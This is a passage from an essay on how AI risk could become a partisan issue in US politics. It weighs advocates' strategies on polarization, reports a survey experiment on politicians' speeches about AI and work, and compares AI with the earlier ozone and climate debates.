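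The last piece of advice is to pay attention to who leads each party. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that every candidate will sound cautious about AI by the general election. It concludes that voters who want a sincerely concerned president must choose one in the primaries, and that advocates have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates in both parties. One reader replied that few people vote on AI, and that successful politicians have learned to ignore groups convinced that their own issue matters most. AI became a more salient issue during 2026, which weakens the first objection but not the second.

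### Should advocates avoid taking sides?

People who want AI risk taken seriously disagree over how much of this advice to follow. Many urge caution because they fear that if one party makes opposition to AI safety part of its identity, Congress will be unable to act when the danger grows. Some recommend keeping a friendly distance from campaigners against bias in AI, whose cause many conservatives associate with the left. Others suggest a confidential database of AI incidents, like the one for aviation, so that politicians at least argue from the same facts. They also warn against treating sceptics as fools, because that makes people defend their first opinion more firmly.

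*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, another LessWrong essay, draws a stricter rule from climate change. It argues that environmentalists had a message for everyone, but fossil fuel companies worked to present it as a left-wing cause, and activists made that easier by campaigning on many other subjects. It concludes that safety organizations should take no position on other issues, their public figures should keep unrelated opinions to themselves, and both should seek allies in each party. The evidence on climate supports the claim about industry better than the claim about activists. Merkley and Stecula traced Republican doubt to what Democratic politicians said about the climate, and did not test whether activists' other causes contributed.

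A reader of the essay gave the opposite advice, arguing that safety advocates had been so wary of the left that many went to work for AI companies and helped them race each other instead of opposing the race from outside. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a fraud rather than a danger, and that Republicans hold power, though from January they will hold the White House but not Congress.

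On November 30, 2026, the LessWrong user garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argued that partisan support helps a position that is already popular. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which read car number plates, many right-wing commentators agreed with him while insisting they disliked him. In garrison's view, only Trump can order a halt to the most advanced AI development, and persuading him will take enormous public pressure, so advocates need partisans, who include many of the people with the largest audiences. garrison also wants donors to fund right-wing groups that work on AI risk, and so does not advise siding with one party.

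The best objection to the garrison view comes from the MMR vaccine. School requirements for it were popular in both parties, then lost the support of many Republicans within a few years. Trump's retreats also show that a president gave way, but not that his voters kept an open mind. But Trump has already given Republicans a cue to dismiss the danger of AI, whatever advocates say, and conservatives' worry has so far held steady, which gives the garrison view some support.

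Leicht disagrees with both camps about publicity. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once AI becomes a leading issue, voters will blame it for unemployment and other troubles whatever the cause, and Congress will write crude laws. He advises advocates to settle the rules that need precision, such as safety tests for the most powerful models, before most voters are paying attention. He admits that this delays the public's say, and that advocates have reason to seek publicity if companies refuse every compromise. His plan also depends on low public attention, and AI's salience was rising quickly by October.

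### An experiment on politicizing AI

Experiments can partly answer whether politicians' speeches about AI inflame the public. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in October and early November 2024, with 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a convenient test afterwards.

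A randomly chosen 3,304 participants read no speech. The others read one of three short speeches about AI, automation and work by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician forecast new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician forecast lost jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the speeches.

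Among people who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. Of the whole group, 17 percent chose the pessimistic petition, 16 percent the balanced one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers measured polarization by multiplying the shares of willing signers who chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, then multiplying by 4. The result is 0 if no willing signer chooses one of these two petitions, and 1 if half choose each. For this group, the rounded figures give 4 × (12/45) × (17/45), or about 0.40. The table shows how each speech changed these results.

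| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Polarization measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points | −0.037 |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points | −0.095 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (could be chance) | +0.013 |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less willing to act and less polarized, which may be why party leaders had said so little about it. The table supports a narrower claim, because the optimistic and balanced speeches discouraged people from signing but the pessimistic speech did not. The pessimistic speech also raised demand for government action the most, and both results are mildly encouraging for advocates of garrison. The balanced speech, which most resembles what advocates of care recommend, reduced polarization but also left fewer people willing to press for action.

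The experiment did not test party cues. Its invented politician had no party, so it cannot predict what happens when Trump or Sanders says the same words. The speeches were also about jobs, and people may respond differently to a warning about losing control of AI. Willingness to sign a petition fell by about 5 points in the United States after either the optimistic or the balanced speech, but the fall in Germany and Italy was 1 to 3 points and could have been chance. Only about 3 percent of participants actually signed one. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the speeches no longer made any difference to their views on policy.

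### Where the comparison with older risks breaks down

CFCs mainly damaged the ozone layer, and the remedy was to replace them. AI could eliminate jobs, harm children, help criminals or escape human control, and no single law addresses all of these. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while the risk of human extinction did worst in every demographic group. Advocates disagree about whether discussing everyday harms draws attention away from extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that everyday harms may be what gets politicians to consider extinction risk. The parties could also divide over jobs or data centres while agreeing on safety tests, so a poll about "AI" may miss both.

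Chemical companies opposed limits on CFCs for more than a decade, but some AI companies are already asking for rules. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It has also paid for political campaigning in favor of regulation, while OpenAI's president helps fund the other side. Karol's account of how interest groups join parties would predict little sorting while the industry remains split. But if each party allied with different companies, that split could become partisan.

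Competition with China makes it harder for the United States to act alone on AI than it was on CFCs. Leading the Future's backers say that regulating AI helps China, which resembles the objection that united the Senate against Kyoto. The objection is stronger for AI because military rivalry may make a government fear for its security as well as its economy. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* replies that the two countries could negotiate a slowdown, and notes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". A treaty binding both countries would answer the objection, as the Montreal Protocol did for American chemical companies, but software would probably be harder to inspect than factory output.

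AI is also changing faster than any of the five older risks did. Nine years after climate change drew wide attention, the two parties' voters still gave nearly the same answers about it. ChatGPT is four years old, and ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* describes AI's political prominence changing within six months. Once Congress learns what the harm is, it may have much less time than it had with ozone to act before the industry is too large to restrain. A fixed technical limit could also be out of date before a court finishes interpreting it.

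Revisable rules matter more for AI than they did for ozone, and the law should specify who may revise them and on what evidence. The lesson about giving businesses a stake also applies to AI, because companies that sell audits or have already paid for safety tests would have reason to defend rules that require them. Advice to act within a certain number of years does not apply. Legislators can still separate whether a danger exists from what to do about it, and vote on safety tests without first agreeing about data centres, jobs or state laws.
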